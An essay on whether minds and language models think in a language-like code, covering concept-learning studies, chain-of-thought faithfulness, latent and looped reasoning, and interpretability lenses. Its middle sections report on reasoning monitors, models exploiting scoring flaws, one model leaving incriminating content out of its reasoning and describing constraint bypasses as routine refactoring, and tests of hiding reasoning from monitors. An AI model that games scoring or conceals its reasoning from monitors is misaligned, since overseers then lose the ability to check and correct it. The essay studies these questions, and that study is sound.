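They list six properties of such a code. It has separate parts, and each part remains the same symbol whatever role it plays. It can apply a predicate to a subject to form a statement that is true or false. It has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The mind can draw inferences from it automatically and without natural language. Its symbols can stand for something abstract, such as a bottle of no particular shape. They still count a code that lacks some of these properties, but they predict that the properties will tend to occur together.

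Studies of how people keep track of objects suggest that the mind has one symbol for an object and others for its features. People can follow several moving items on a screen even when the items change colour or the viewers have forgotten their colours. They can forget an object's colour and remember its orientation, or the reverse. They may remember which book they saw but not whether it was open, or remember one object as having another's colour. These mistakes would be harder to explain if memories were like pictures. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape, so we wouldn't expect one to disappear without the other.

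English words probably don't explain these results, because some of the effects persist when people have to keep repeating words aloud, and infants who can't yet talk may keep track of an object after losing its features. The findings are weaker evidence that the medium is a language at all, because records that aren't sentences can produce similar errors. A hotel receptionist who keeps a card for each guest, with boxes for room and arrival date, can also lose one entry or copy it onto the wrong card. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that object representations are more like sentences than these cards are, but nobody seems to have tested whether they include "not" or "or".

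Concept learning is a better place to look for logical symbols. In a study by Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues, people worked out from examples what an invented word meant. "Wudsy", for instance, might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers compared people's learning with that of computer models that had different basic symbols. Models that only judged similarity to earlier examples matched people poorly. Models that built all their logic from one operation matched them better, and models with separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and so on did better still. Adding "all" and "some" improved the match again.

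The comparison between one operation and several is interesting because both can express the same logical combinations. The operation NAND means "not both". With nothing else, a mind could represent "blue or green" as:

(blue NAND blue) NAND (green NAND green)

A mind whose only logical operation is NAND ("not both") can express "blue or green" as "(blue NAND blue) NAND (green NAND green)". "Blue NAND blue" means "not blue", so the whole formula means "not both not-blue and not-green". It uses three operations, where a mind with a symbol for "or" uses one. If people find concepts with shorter formulas easier to learn, the two minds will find different concepts easy, and researchers can look for that difference.

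But this works only if the formulas stay the same length. A mind that began with NAND could label the longer formula the first time it needed it, then use the label as a single symbol and find "or" easy too. So the experiment is evidence that "or" behaves like a basic symbol by the time people do the task, whether or not it was one originally.

Piantadosi has also emphasised how little a code needs to contain. *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* points out that systems such as the lambda calculus and combinatory logic start with little more than rules for combining functions, yet can do anything a computer can do. For instance, a code could represent "true" as the instruction "take the first of two things" and "false" as "take the second". To work out "A and B", it applies A to the pair (B, false). If A is true, it takes the first, B, and if A is false, it takes the second, "false".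 This gives the right answer without any symbol for "and", so a researcher who looked for one inside such a mind would find only instructions for choosing between things.

The same steps can even carry out different mathematical operations. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, because it places each number at a distance equal to its logarithm. Someone who measured the lengths with an ordinary ruler would think it was adding. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* argues that an encoded computation is generally indeterminate in this way, so its causal structure doesn't settle whether it is addition or multiplication. This may underestimate how much the computation's connections with the rest of the world could settle. An engineer who uses the slide rule to work out the area of a floor is multiplying, and the carpet will fit only if he reads the scale correctly. For a mind, such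 connections would have to include perception and action.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe another comparison between people and models. French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes had to find the odd shape in a group. A model that stored each shape as a list of properties matched people better than several neural networks did. In another study, people watched a sequence of dots and guessed where the next would appear. The complexity of the pattern in a "language of geometry" predicted their mistakes.

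The main reply is that a successful model may describe which conclusions people tend to draw without describing how they draw them. Suppose someone sees that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and has to guess what goes with 4. One learner could consider many possible straight lines and raise the probability of those that fit. A small neural network could instead adjust the strengths of its connections a few times. Under suitable assumptions, the two will make the same predictions, although the network has no list of lines and assigns them no probabilities. Similarly, a model that uses logical formulas may correctly predict that people find "blue or green" easy even if they have no formulas in their heads.

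Researchers can also give a network particular expectations by training it on many related tasks, so that it learns a new task of the same kind from a few examples. Networks trained this way have matched human performance on some abstract tasks without explicit symbols for the abstractions. Other networks develop internal structure with parts, but the parts vary by degrees.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that networks may come to match all of their data, since a large enough network can approximate virtually any function. They claim only that models with a language of thought sometimes match people better than competing models do, and that the details of people's errors and timing are evidence about the process. That is reasonable, but when a symbolic model beats five networks, the result counts against only those five, and there are indefinitely many others. I think their evidence makes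 it likely that much thinking uses representations with reusable parts, and that English doesn't supply those parts. The behaviour studied so far provides little evidence about whether the parts are separate symbols or patterns that vary by degrees.

### When the answer exists but costs too much to find

Even where behaviour is enough in principle to identify a process, an observer may be unable to do so in practice. Turing gave an early example in 1950. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. It took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried.

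The replies contain plenty of information. If each unit held one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so if wrong programs reply more or less at random, about 19 replies should eliminate nearly all the programs that behave differently from the real one. If each unit held 40 binary digits, it would take about 750 replies. This is like having more ciphertext than the unicity distance. But nobody could check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs one at a time, and the replies of a well-designed program don't show when a guess is nearly right.

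Learning theory makes Turing's point more precise. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant studied machines with a finite number of states, like the two counting machines but larger. They proved that if certain widely used codes are secure, no efficient method can learn all such machines from random examples, even well enough to predict their yes-or-no answers noticeably better than chance.

The proof relies on public-key codes, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose an observer collects thousands of encrypted messages, each a single "yes" or "no", along with a machine's decryptions of them, and tries to learn how the machine works. She could have produced the same collection without the machine, by choosing a "yes" or "no" each time and encrypting it herself. So if she could learn from the collection how to decrypt new messages,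 anyone could break the code. Kearns and Valiant showed how to arrange the messages so that a fairly small machine of the simple kind could decrypt them.

An observer who can choose the inputs can learn more than one who only watches. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently find the smallest finite-state machine that matches the behaviour if she can test any string and is given a counterexample to each wrong hypothesis. Choosing the inputs may not help with richer programs. Cryptographers can construct short programs whose replies, under standard assumptions, no efficient observer can distinguish from random ones, whatever inputs she chooses.

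These results concern the machines that are hardest to work out from their behaviour, and some use programs designed to keep secrets. Nothing suggests that Anna's mind is like that. Her sister predicts much of what she will do, and children learn to understand other people without breaking a code. But Anna's brain is vastly more complicated than Turing's program, so although her behaviour would eventually rule out a theory, this could take longer than a human lifetime.

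The two kinds of ignorance need different remedies. More answers and faster computers would never show whether the sealed box has two states or four, because both machines give the same answers. The same resources could in principle identify Turing's program, or one that behaves just like it, because any program that behaves differently gives a different answer to at least one input. The dispute over Mentalese involves both kinds of ignorance. If two theories differ only in their codes, as Anderson's do, psychologists need evidence about the architecture or the brain. If the theories predict different errors, psychologists need to find a task on which those predictions differ.

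## Whether a language model computes in the words it writes

Engineers designed the architecture of a language model and know every operation in it, whereas psychologists have to infer the architecture of the human mind. We can therefore say exactly where English words enter and leave a model's computation.

### How a model produces a sentence

Suppose a model receives the text "The street is wet but the sky is clear. In the night it probably". It produces the next word as follows:

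1. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, though it does no harm to think of them all as words. It replaces each word with a list of numbers, always the same list for the same word.
2. The first layer of the network changes every list. Part of this work is attention, an operation that brings information from the lists at earlier words into the list at a later one.
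3. The second layer does the same to the results of the first, and so on, often through several dozen layers.
4. From the last layer's list at the final word, "probably", the model calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. "Rained" might get 80%, "snowed" 5% and "froze" 1%.
5. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, say "rained", and adds it to the text.
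6. The cycle begins again with the longer text.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, put the cycle into a formula. If *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁ are the words the model has written so far, then

*p* = LLM(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the full set of probabilities, and the next word, *y*ₜ, is a random draw from it.

A model that reasons in writing uses the same cycle for its reasoning and its answer. It writes its steps, then a special marker that ends them, then the answer. This design doesn't require the steps to describe the model's activations. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), developers typically train such models by rewarding correct final answers. The training changes the written steps only indirectly, by favouring whatever leads to those answers, much as it changes the activations.

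### Numbers within a step, words between steps

At the start of each cycle, the model arguably contains an English sentence, because each list of numbers stands for one word and a sentence can take the form of numbers as well as of ink. The layers then mix the lists. After a few layers, the list at "bank" differs depending on whether the other words concern rivers or money. This is a little like Harman's numbered word senses, except that the list may also carry information about the tone of the passage or about which words are likely to come next. By then the numbers no longer correspond one by one to English words, so the medium of computation stops being identical to the outer language within a single cycle. The two could still match in structure, because the numbers might represent grammatical relations.

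A model can also draw conclusions within a single step. If it must name the country of Mozart's birthplace in one word, it cannot write "Salzburg" first. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such questions. In some models, early layers worked out the intermediate fact and later layers used it. In other cases, models went straight from the subject to the answer, as a model might if it had often seen "Mozart" near "Austria". When researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

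Between steps, the words matter much more. Korbak and colleagues explain that a layer can use what lower layers have computed, at the same word or at earlier ones, but not the results of the layers above it. A result from a high layer can reach a low one only through the word the model writes. Once the model has written "Salzburg", the first layer can use it on the next cycle. Pan and colleagues describe parts of the attention operation that specialise in using words the model has already written. For example, when one model was numbering the steps of a procedure, these parts picked out "Step 4" as the model was about to write "Step 5".

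In the formula, each new word depends only on the text so far and a random draw. If someone stops a model halfway through a problem and gives the text to an identical copy, the copy will assign the same probabilities to the next word as the original would have, because it can recalculate all the earlier activations from the text. In an ordinary language model, the text determines everything that carries over from one step to the next. A person who took over Anna's half-finished calculation from her notes, by contrast, might not continue as she would. But the model's text still doesn't spell out its reasoning, because the copy also has to repeat the computation that was never written down.

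### How far this resembles Harman's view

Harman's incorporation view holds that a person who learns English adds it to the system she thinks with. This view fits some of a language model's computation well. A sentence in the model's written reasoning affects what the model does next, even if nobody reads it, so the sentence is part of the computation and not only a way to communicate the result.

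However, on Harman's original view Ruth doesn't need to convert Ben's sentence, whereas a model converts every word into numbers before using it, and converts numbers into a word when it has finished. This makes it similar to the speakers and hearers of the decoding view, except that the model sends the message to itself. The model's text also differs from Harman's analysed sentences because it is an ordinary string of English words, ambiguities included, so the analysis has to come from the activations.

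The closest human comparison may be Clark's pencil and paper. Someone who writes down a subtotal and reads it again uses the written figure in her calculation but does the adding in her head. The comparison isn't perfect, because she could also remember the subtotal without writing it down, and an ordinary model has no comparable memory that would let it continue from a result computed in its high layers.

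### When a model has to write

Korbak and colleagues argue from this limit on memory that hard problems force a model to reason in writing. Suppose a model has to square a large number, divide the result by another, keep the remainder, and repeat the process for 300 rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to skip ahead without knowing the factors of the divisor. If the model has 60 layers and each round uses at least one, it can complete at most 60 rounds in a single pass through them. To do 300 rounds, it needs at least five successive passes, so it must write down something about its progress at least four times between them.

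The numbers are only illustrative, and one round would probably take many layers. But the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because any fixed number of layers is too small for a long enough chain of steps. Pan and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of fixed depth can't solve some problems whose demands grow with the length of the input, such as working out whether two towns on a map are connected by road. The proof relies on a standard assumption about how much computers can speed up such problems by doing many operations at once.

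The argument shows that the model has to write something, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use "Tuesday" to record that a remainder was even. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but they expect readable text on empirical grounds, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. Later training could weaken this tendency. If developers reward only correct answers, the reward does not favor legible text, and in earlier experiments with such rewards, models sometimes drifted away from ordinary English. Rewarding reasoning for looking sensible carries a different risk, since the text might improve without the underlying computation changing to match.

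A model may also tend to write steps that it doesn't need to write. Asked for 7 + 5, it may write "7 plus 5 makes 12" before it answers, although it could have answered at once. The text may then play no part in producing the answer, like the remarks of a person who talks while tying her shoelaces. If the model does need the text, some of the computation has to pass through it.

We can often tell the two cases apart by letting the model write only the answer. Pan and colleagues report an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and symbolic logic, and far less with most other tasks. Sometimes the reasoning made the answers worse, especially on tasks that people also do worse when they deliberate. So the argument from memory applies to only some of what models write.

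The range of tasks that require writing also shrinks as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave competition mathematics problems to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, without letting it reason in writing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data. If the figure is even roughly right, Astra can solve problems in its activations that Sol would have had to work out in writing.

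### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a factor. They might ask a model a multiple-choice question 100 times, then another 100 times with a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model chooses C 20 times without the remark and 70 times with it, the remark evidently affected its answers. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

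About 20 of the 70 runs would probably have ended in C anyway, and in these the model might truthfully leave the professor out. A perfectly faithful model might mention him in only 50 of the 70 runs, or about 71%. A rate of 70% would thus be no cause for concern, but a rate of 30% would mean the reasoning often left out something that had changed the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite studies by Turpin, Chen and others as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how models reach their answers.

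Such an omission doesn't show that the written steps had no effect. The professor's opinion might have biased the model towards C, and the model might then have relied on its written steps to reach that answer. To find out whether the steps matter, researchers can change one of them and let the model continue. Suppose it is multiplying 14 by 12 and has written "14 × 10 = 140" and "14 × 2 = 28". If they change 28 to 38 and the model answers 178, it was using the written figure. If it still answers 168, it may not have used the text, or it may have checked the figure and corrected the mistake.

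Inserting a hint tests whether the text includes something that influenced the answer, while changing a step tests whether the text itself influences the answer. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Its text could correctly identify the professor's influence in a sentence that had no effect on the answer. Or its answer could depend on every line of a calculation, while the text leaves out what led the model to use that method.

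There is also some evidence that models don't always use the literal content of the steps. People often show a model a few worked examples before asking it a question, and Pan and colleagues report that these can help even when their reasoning is invalid, as long as they are relevant and coherently arranged. The model may be learning from the examples what a solution should look like. But somebody else wrote these steps, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the steps a model writes for itself.

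A model's written reasoning can reveal something important even if it leaves out many smaller influences on the answer. For instance, Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit a flaw in how a task is scored, they often state in their reasoning that they are going to do so. It is harder to interpret the omission of a suspected influence. If the task was too hard to do without writing, and the written steps fully account for the answer, the omission is some evidence that the influence played no part, but it is hardly any evidence if the model could have answered at once.

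*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two simpler measures: legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage, or how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text. Another language model does the scoring, so the method is cheap to run. However, a good score doesn't prove that the text is faithful. A model that chose C because of the professor could still write a clear and complete argument for C.

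### What OpenAI found in its newest model

When it released Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, though it also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Most of the evidence for the warning came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. But the system card reports that Astra was also harder to monitor in tests without such instructions, which are more direct evidence of how the model normally uses its text.

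In these tests, Astra does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its written reasoning and answers a question about what it did. In some tests, OpenAI has inserted a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program gets round the rules of the task.

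OpenAI's score roughly multiplies how often the monitor recognises a behaviour that is present by how often it correctly reports that a behaviour is absent. A monitor that always answers "yes" detects every case but is never right when the behaviour is absent, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72.

Monitors given the written reasoning did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers, and they generally did better the more the model had written. This is good evidence that the text contains information about how these models work. At most lengths, though, monitors given only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less, and more often writing no reasoning at all. It suggests that Astra has less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. In three sets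 of tasks, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length.

A model that writes no reasoning leaves out the professor's opinion, but it doesn't give a misleading reason for choosing C. Two other sets of tasks are more troubling, because Astra scored lower than Sol on them even when it wrote as much. The inserted material changed how often Astra gave certain answers, yet in its written reasoning Astra gave what looked like independent grounds for them. In one of these sets, on health questions, Astra acknowledged the inserted material in its final answers more often than Sol did, so the text labelled as reasoning isn't always the best place to look for a model's reasons.

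In one set of coding tasks, the two models also described the same behaviour differently. Astra tended to describe getting round a constraint as ordinary reorganising of the code, while Sol called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but it shows how a reader can follow every sentence of the reasoning and still misunderstand what the model is doing.

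The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense to a reader with the right background. Vygotsky thought that understanding inner speech also takes background knowledge, because inner speech leaves out what the thinker already knows. A model may still be able to use an abbreviated step in its computation because it has the rest of the text as context, but an outside reader may need help.

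OpenAI also reports that Astra is much better than earlier models at following instructions about what its written reasoning should contain. But when Astra needed to write its reasoning down, OpenAI found no sign that it could hide that reasoning in text about something else. This supports Korbak and colleagues' distinction. As of September 2026, written reasoning still seems readable where a model depends on it, but the most capable models depend on it for fewer tasks.

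### Passing on more than one word

When a language model chooses a word, it discards much of the information in its activations. A choice among 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. Researchers have therefore tried to let models reason without reducing each result to a word, an approach called latent reasoning.

The simplest method is to pass on a blend of the possible words instead of choosing one. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. The program multiplies each number in the list for "left" by 0.6 and each number in the list for "right" by 0.4, adds the two lists, and feeds the sum into the next cycle. Many researchers hoped this would let a model explore both possibilities at once.

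Wu and colleagues tested the idea on three models with eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The models' average scores were lower with blends (72.1, 80.1 and 79.2) than with ordinary written reasoning (78.5, 82.4 and 83.0). After a blend, a model usually made almost the same prediction as it did after the blend's most probable word alone. Both words left traces in the model's first two or three layers, but the traces of the less probable one then faded.

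So when these models received a blend of words, they mostly treated it as a single word. This may be because all three had learned to reason by receiving one definite word at a time, so it doesn't show that they can think only in English. Wu and colleagues also found that adding randomness to the blends raised the scores above those for ordinary written reasoning. The poor results therefore seem to have come partly from always following the most probable path, and not from a general need for single words.

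### Going through the layers again

Another method is to send the activations through some of the layers more than once before producing a word. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it an effective depth of 44 layers without the extra memory that 22 new layers would require.

Looping became controversial in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used it in part of Astra. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that the results of each loop go back into the same layers without becoming text. He cites studies in which looped models performed as well as ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Several safety experts worried less about the legibility of Astra itself than about what would happen if other companies took the method further. OpenAI's researchers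 replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Astra still reasons in writing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The results for Astra without written reasoning suggest one way this could happen. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that running through 32 layers twice doesn't make a model inherently harder to monitor than running through 64 layers once. This seems right as far as the argument from memory goes, because both models can perform the same number of successive operations between one word and the next. But looping makes it easier to increase that number, so a heavily looped model might rarely need to write.

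A more radical design, called Coconut, reasons without choosing a word at each step. It takes the final list of numbers from one cycle and uses it as the input to the next, as though it were the list for a word. If someone switched off such a system halfway through a problem and gave its text to an identical copy, the copy would have only the question and would have to start again. A copy of an ordinary looped model could continue from the text, because that model still turns its result into a word before moving on.

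### What each kind of reasoning can do

Xu and Sato (2026) compare the two kinds of reasoning mathematically in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They represent a problem as a network of small operations, some of which use the results of others. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation uses the result of the one before.

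Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes 1,023 additions. But we can add the numbers in pairs, all at the same time, which leaves 512 totals, then add those in pairs, and so on, until one total is left after ten rounds. This network has a size of about 1,023 and a depth of ten. Squaring a number and taking the remainder, 1,023 times in a row, also takes about 1,023 operations if we count each square and remainder as one. But each operation needs the result of the previous one, so the depth of this network is also about 1,023.

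Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can solve such problems in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, because the model can write down one result after another. Latent reasoning can solve them in a number of rounds proportional to the network's depth, because one set of activations can hold many results at once.

| Problem | Written steps, roughly | Latent rounds, roughly |
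|---|---|---|
| Add 1,024 numbers | 1,023 | 10 |
| Square and take the remainder 1,023 times | 1,023 | 1,023 |

To achieve this saving, the latent model in the proof has to grow in proportion to the size of the network, because it has to store everything internally. The writing model doesn't have to grow in this way because it can use the page as storage.

Xu and Sato also show that the advantage of latent reasoning isn't just an artifact of their proof. Let TCᵏ be the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve when, for inputs of length *n*, their depth grows no faster than (log *n*)ᵏ and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. With about (log *n*)ᵏ rounds, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If deeper circuits of this kind can solve more problems,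 as theorists generally assume, then latent reasoning can solve some problems that a model can't solve in the same number of written steps.

Written reasoning has its own advantage, which comes from the random choice of each word. Suppose we want to count the ways to colour a large map so that no two neighbouring countries match. An exact count may take impossibly long, but random samples sometimes give a good estimate. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can produce reliable estimates in some cases where latent reasoning without random choices can't feasibly find the exact number.

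These theorems describe what a model could do with the right connections between its units. They don't show that training would find those connections, and they allow a different model for each length of input. But they do show that reasoning without words can be useful for reasons unrelated to concealment. A developer who wanted only speed would have some reason to prefer latent reasoning for problems that divide into many independent parts.

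They are less informative about whether reasoning needs a language-like medium. The operations in Xu and Sato's networks could combine symbols by strict rules, as Mentalese would, and a latent model could carry out many of these operations at once. So a model that reasons without English might still use a medium structured like a language.

### Two agents with their own code

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) argues from an experiment that efficient thinking in artificial systems need not be language-like. He begins with a thought experiment in which two artificial agents develop a private code while working together, and then have to use a code that people can understand. Zhang argues that if the agents had been thinking in something like language, their performance should drop only a little after the change. A large drop would suggest that they think in some other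 way.

In his simulation, two small neural networks each control an agent on a grid of 25 squares. The agents start in fixed corners, and a treasure appears on a random square. Both agents have to be on that square at the same time. Each can see its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. At every step, each agent sends the other one of four symbols. Some pairs learned for themselves when to send each symbol. For other pairs, Zhang fixed the code in advance, so that the symbol showed the treasure's direction from the sender.

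He trained the agents for 500 rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. Over the last 100 rounds, the pairs that learned their own code needed an average of 28.7 steps, and the pairs with the fixed code needed 43.2, which is 50.5% more. Zhang writes in his conclusion that the learned code took 50.5% fewer steps, but the correct figure is about 34%.

However, the experiment doesn't carry out the thought experiment. Zhang trained the two groups separately, so no pair developed a code and then had to give it up. Translating thoughts from one medium into another can't explain the difference if the agents with the fixed code never had a different code to translate from. Those particular symbols might have made the task harder to learn.

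The fixed code is also a poor substitute for a language. It has four symbols and no grammar for combining them, and the learned code uses the same four symbols. Zhang acknowledges that his fixed code is much simpler than a language and proposes using a richer one. The experiment compares two sets of signals, and one can be more useful than the other without either being evidence of how the agents think.

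The agents may not have needed to communicate, since each could see the treasure, walk to it and wait there. On this grid, no agent is ever more than eight moves from the treasure, but the better group took an average of 28.7 steps. Even allowing for the roughly one move in ten that agents made at random, that average suggests the group had not learned the task well.

One of Zhang's measurements also seems to be wrong. He reports that the learned code reached 2.6 bits per symbol, but one of four symbols can carry at most two bits. Elsewhere he reports that two of the four symbols made up 77% of the messages, which would limit the code to about 1.8 bits per symbol.

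A better test would use a task that the agents can't do without communicating. It would train one group of agents with their own code, switch them to a code with a grammar, and give them enough time to learn it. If they remained slower than agents who had used the second code from the start, that would be some evidence of a lasting mismatch between that code and the way they compute. Researchers would still have to look at the activations to find out whether the agents' computation is itself language-like.

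## What a model's internal states show about its written reasoning

Someone with access to a language model can investigate how it reached an answer without relying on what it wrote. She can change any of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and run it again from the same point. She knows every operation in the network but still has to work out what the numbers mean. If the 2,041st number in a list is 0.7, that might relate to rain, grammar or the tone of the passage.

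This access makes the comparison with code-breaking more accurate in several ways. Ruth's behaviour was like a ciphertext missing most of its letters, whereas a recording of a model's activations is complete. The investigator can also choose the inputs, so she can collect as many paired examples as she likes, such as the activations for a thousand sentences about rain and a thousand about snow. With Moore's machines, one test could spoil the next, but she can restart the model before each test. When she thinks she has decoded a pattern, she can alter it and see whether the output changes, as researchers did with Dennett's locusts.

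Another weak point is that the unicity distance depends on how predictable the plaintext is, and nobody has a sample of plaintext in a model's internal medium or knows that such a medium exists. The activations also leave out any facts about the outside world that help determine what a thought is about, such as which Tom is Anna's brother.

### Reading a layer as if it were the last

A model chooses its next word by comparing the last layer's list of numbers with a stored list for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results. If the last layer's list is (2, 1), and the stored lists are (3, 1) for "rained" and (1, 2) for "snowed", "rained" scores 7 and "snowed" scores 4. A method called the logit lens does the same with the list from an earlier layer, as though the model had to stop there and produce a word.

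The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use their numbers in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true only late in the network. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the lens to a Llama model writing a French story about a boat on a calm lake. The words the lens produced were easier to interpret from the middle layers onward.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They worked for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to each number would affect the final lists, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 pieces of text. If *h* is the list at some layer, *J* the table of average effects for that layer and *W* the table of stored lists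 for words, then

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. If *J* leaves the list unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because it picks out states that tend to make the model say a word at some point, in many contexts, even if it isn't about to say the word now.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced only the "spider" part of the activations with the corresponding "ant" part, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

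The swap shows that the model used "spider", whereas reading the layer shows only that it was there. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" generally worked at earlier layers than swapping "eight" for "six", which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. If swapping "spider" changed the answer only because its pattern contained a bit of "eight", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

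### Whether multilingual models think in English

The same tools have revived the question of what language thought is in, since a model that answers in Chinese may have English words in its middle layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) gave Llama models prompts with one correct next word in a language other than English, such as Chinese, and tracked the probabilities of that word and its English equivalent from layer to layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises this and later work as evidence that multilingual models often process other languages through English.

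Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" and the word "Chinese". When the researchers intervened to replace "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, is more cautious. Anthropic invited him and others to respond to the work, and published the responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda suspects that the lists for "big" and 大 are similar, and that English words may score higher partly because their lists contain larger numbers. If the list for "big" were (3, 3) and the one for 大 (2, 2), an activation of (2, 1) would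 give "big" a score of 9 and 大 a score of 6, even though it fits both words equally well. On balance, Nanda still thinks Claude represents things in English by default, but he expects Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and English.

The result also depends on which words the researchers look for. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) added up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and set a minimum of 0.1 to avoid false matches. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's internal language. Changing the subject matter or the list of candidate languages made fairly little difference, but the pattern across layers could differ substantially between models.

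Training seems to matter too. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared the Chinese model Qwen-3 with Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. At the first word of its reasoning, Qwen-3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were alike until the last few layers, where only Swallow turned to English. The study used only the logit lens and describes its results as suggestive.

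Even if the English labels are accurate, the state behind them may be a concept shared by many languages. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted an activation pattern for "opposite" from English prompts and added it to prompts that mixed two tasks: giving opposites in Spanish and translating from Spanish into English. The model became more likely to give the opposite in Spanish, not in English. So the pattern seems to have carried the instruction "give the opposite", while the prompt determined the language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a stricter test, which averages the activations for "mill" over several language pairs. It then replaces the activations for "skirt" with this average while the model translates into French. If the model writes the French word for "mill", the averaged state must carry a meaning that the model can express in French.

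Researchers can also look for shared concepts by breaking activations into patterns called features. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns a large collection of features and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages in which it is active. Suppose 60 features are active when a model solves a problem in English, 60 when it solves the problem in French, and 40 in both. Then half of the 80 features involved are shared. According to *LinguaMap*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found internal circuits that serve several languages, though often with English as the default.

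But a feature shared by two languages may affect the model's predictions differently in each, or not at all. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore proposes moving the values of the shared features from the model's run in one language into its run in the other and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

Such exchanges also need careful controls. *Beyond Language* (2026) replaced a model's activations for content in mathematical notation with its activations for the same content in English prose. On average, 65% to 73% of the model's ten most likely next words stayed the same. This may mean that prose and notation share an internal form, but it may also partly mean that the exchange had little effect. The paper replaced only the activations at the last word, and the exchange worked best in early and middle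 layers, so later layers could still have used information from the rest of the notation.

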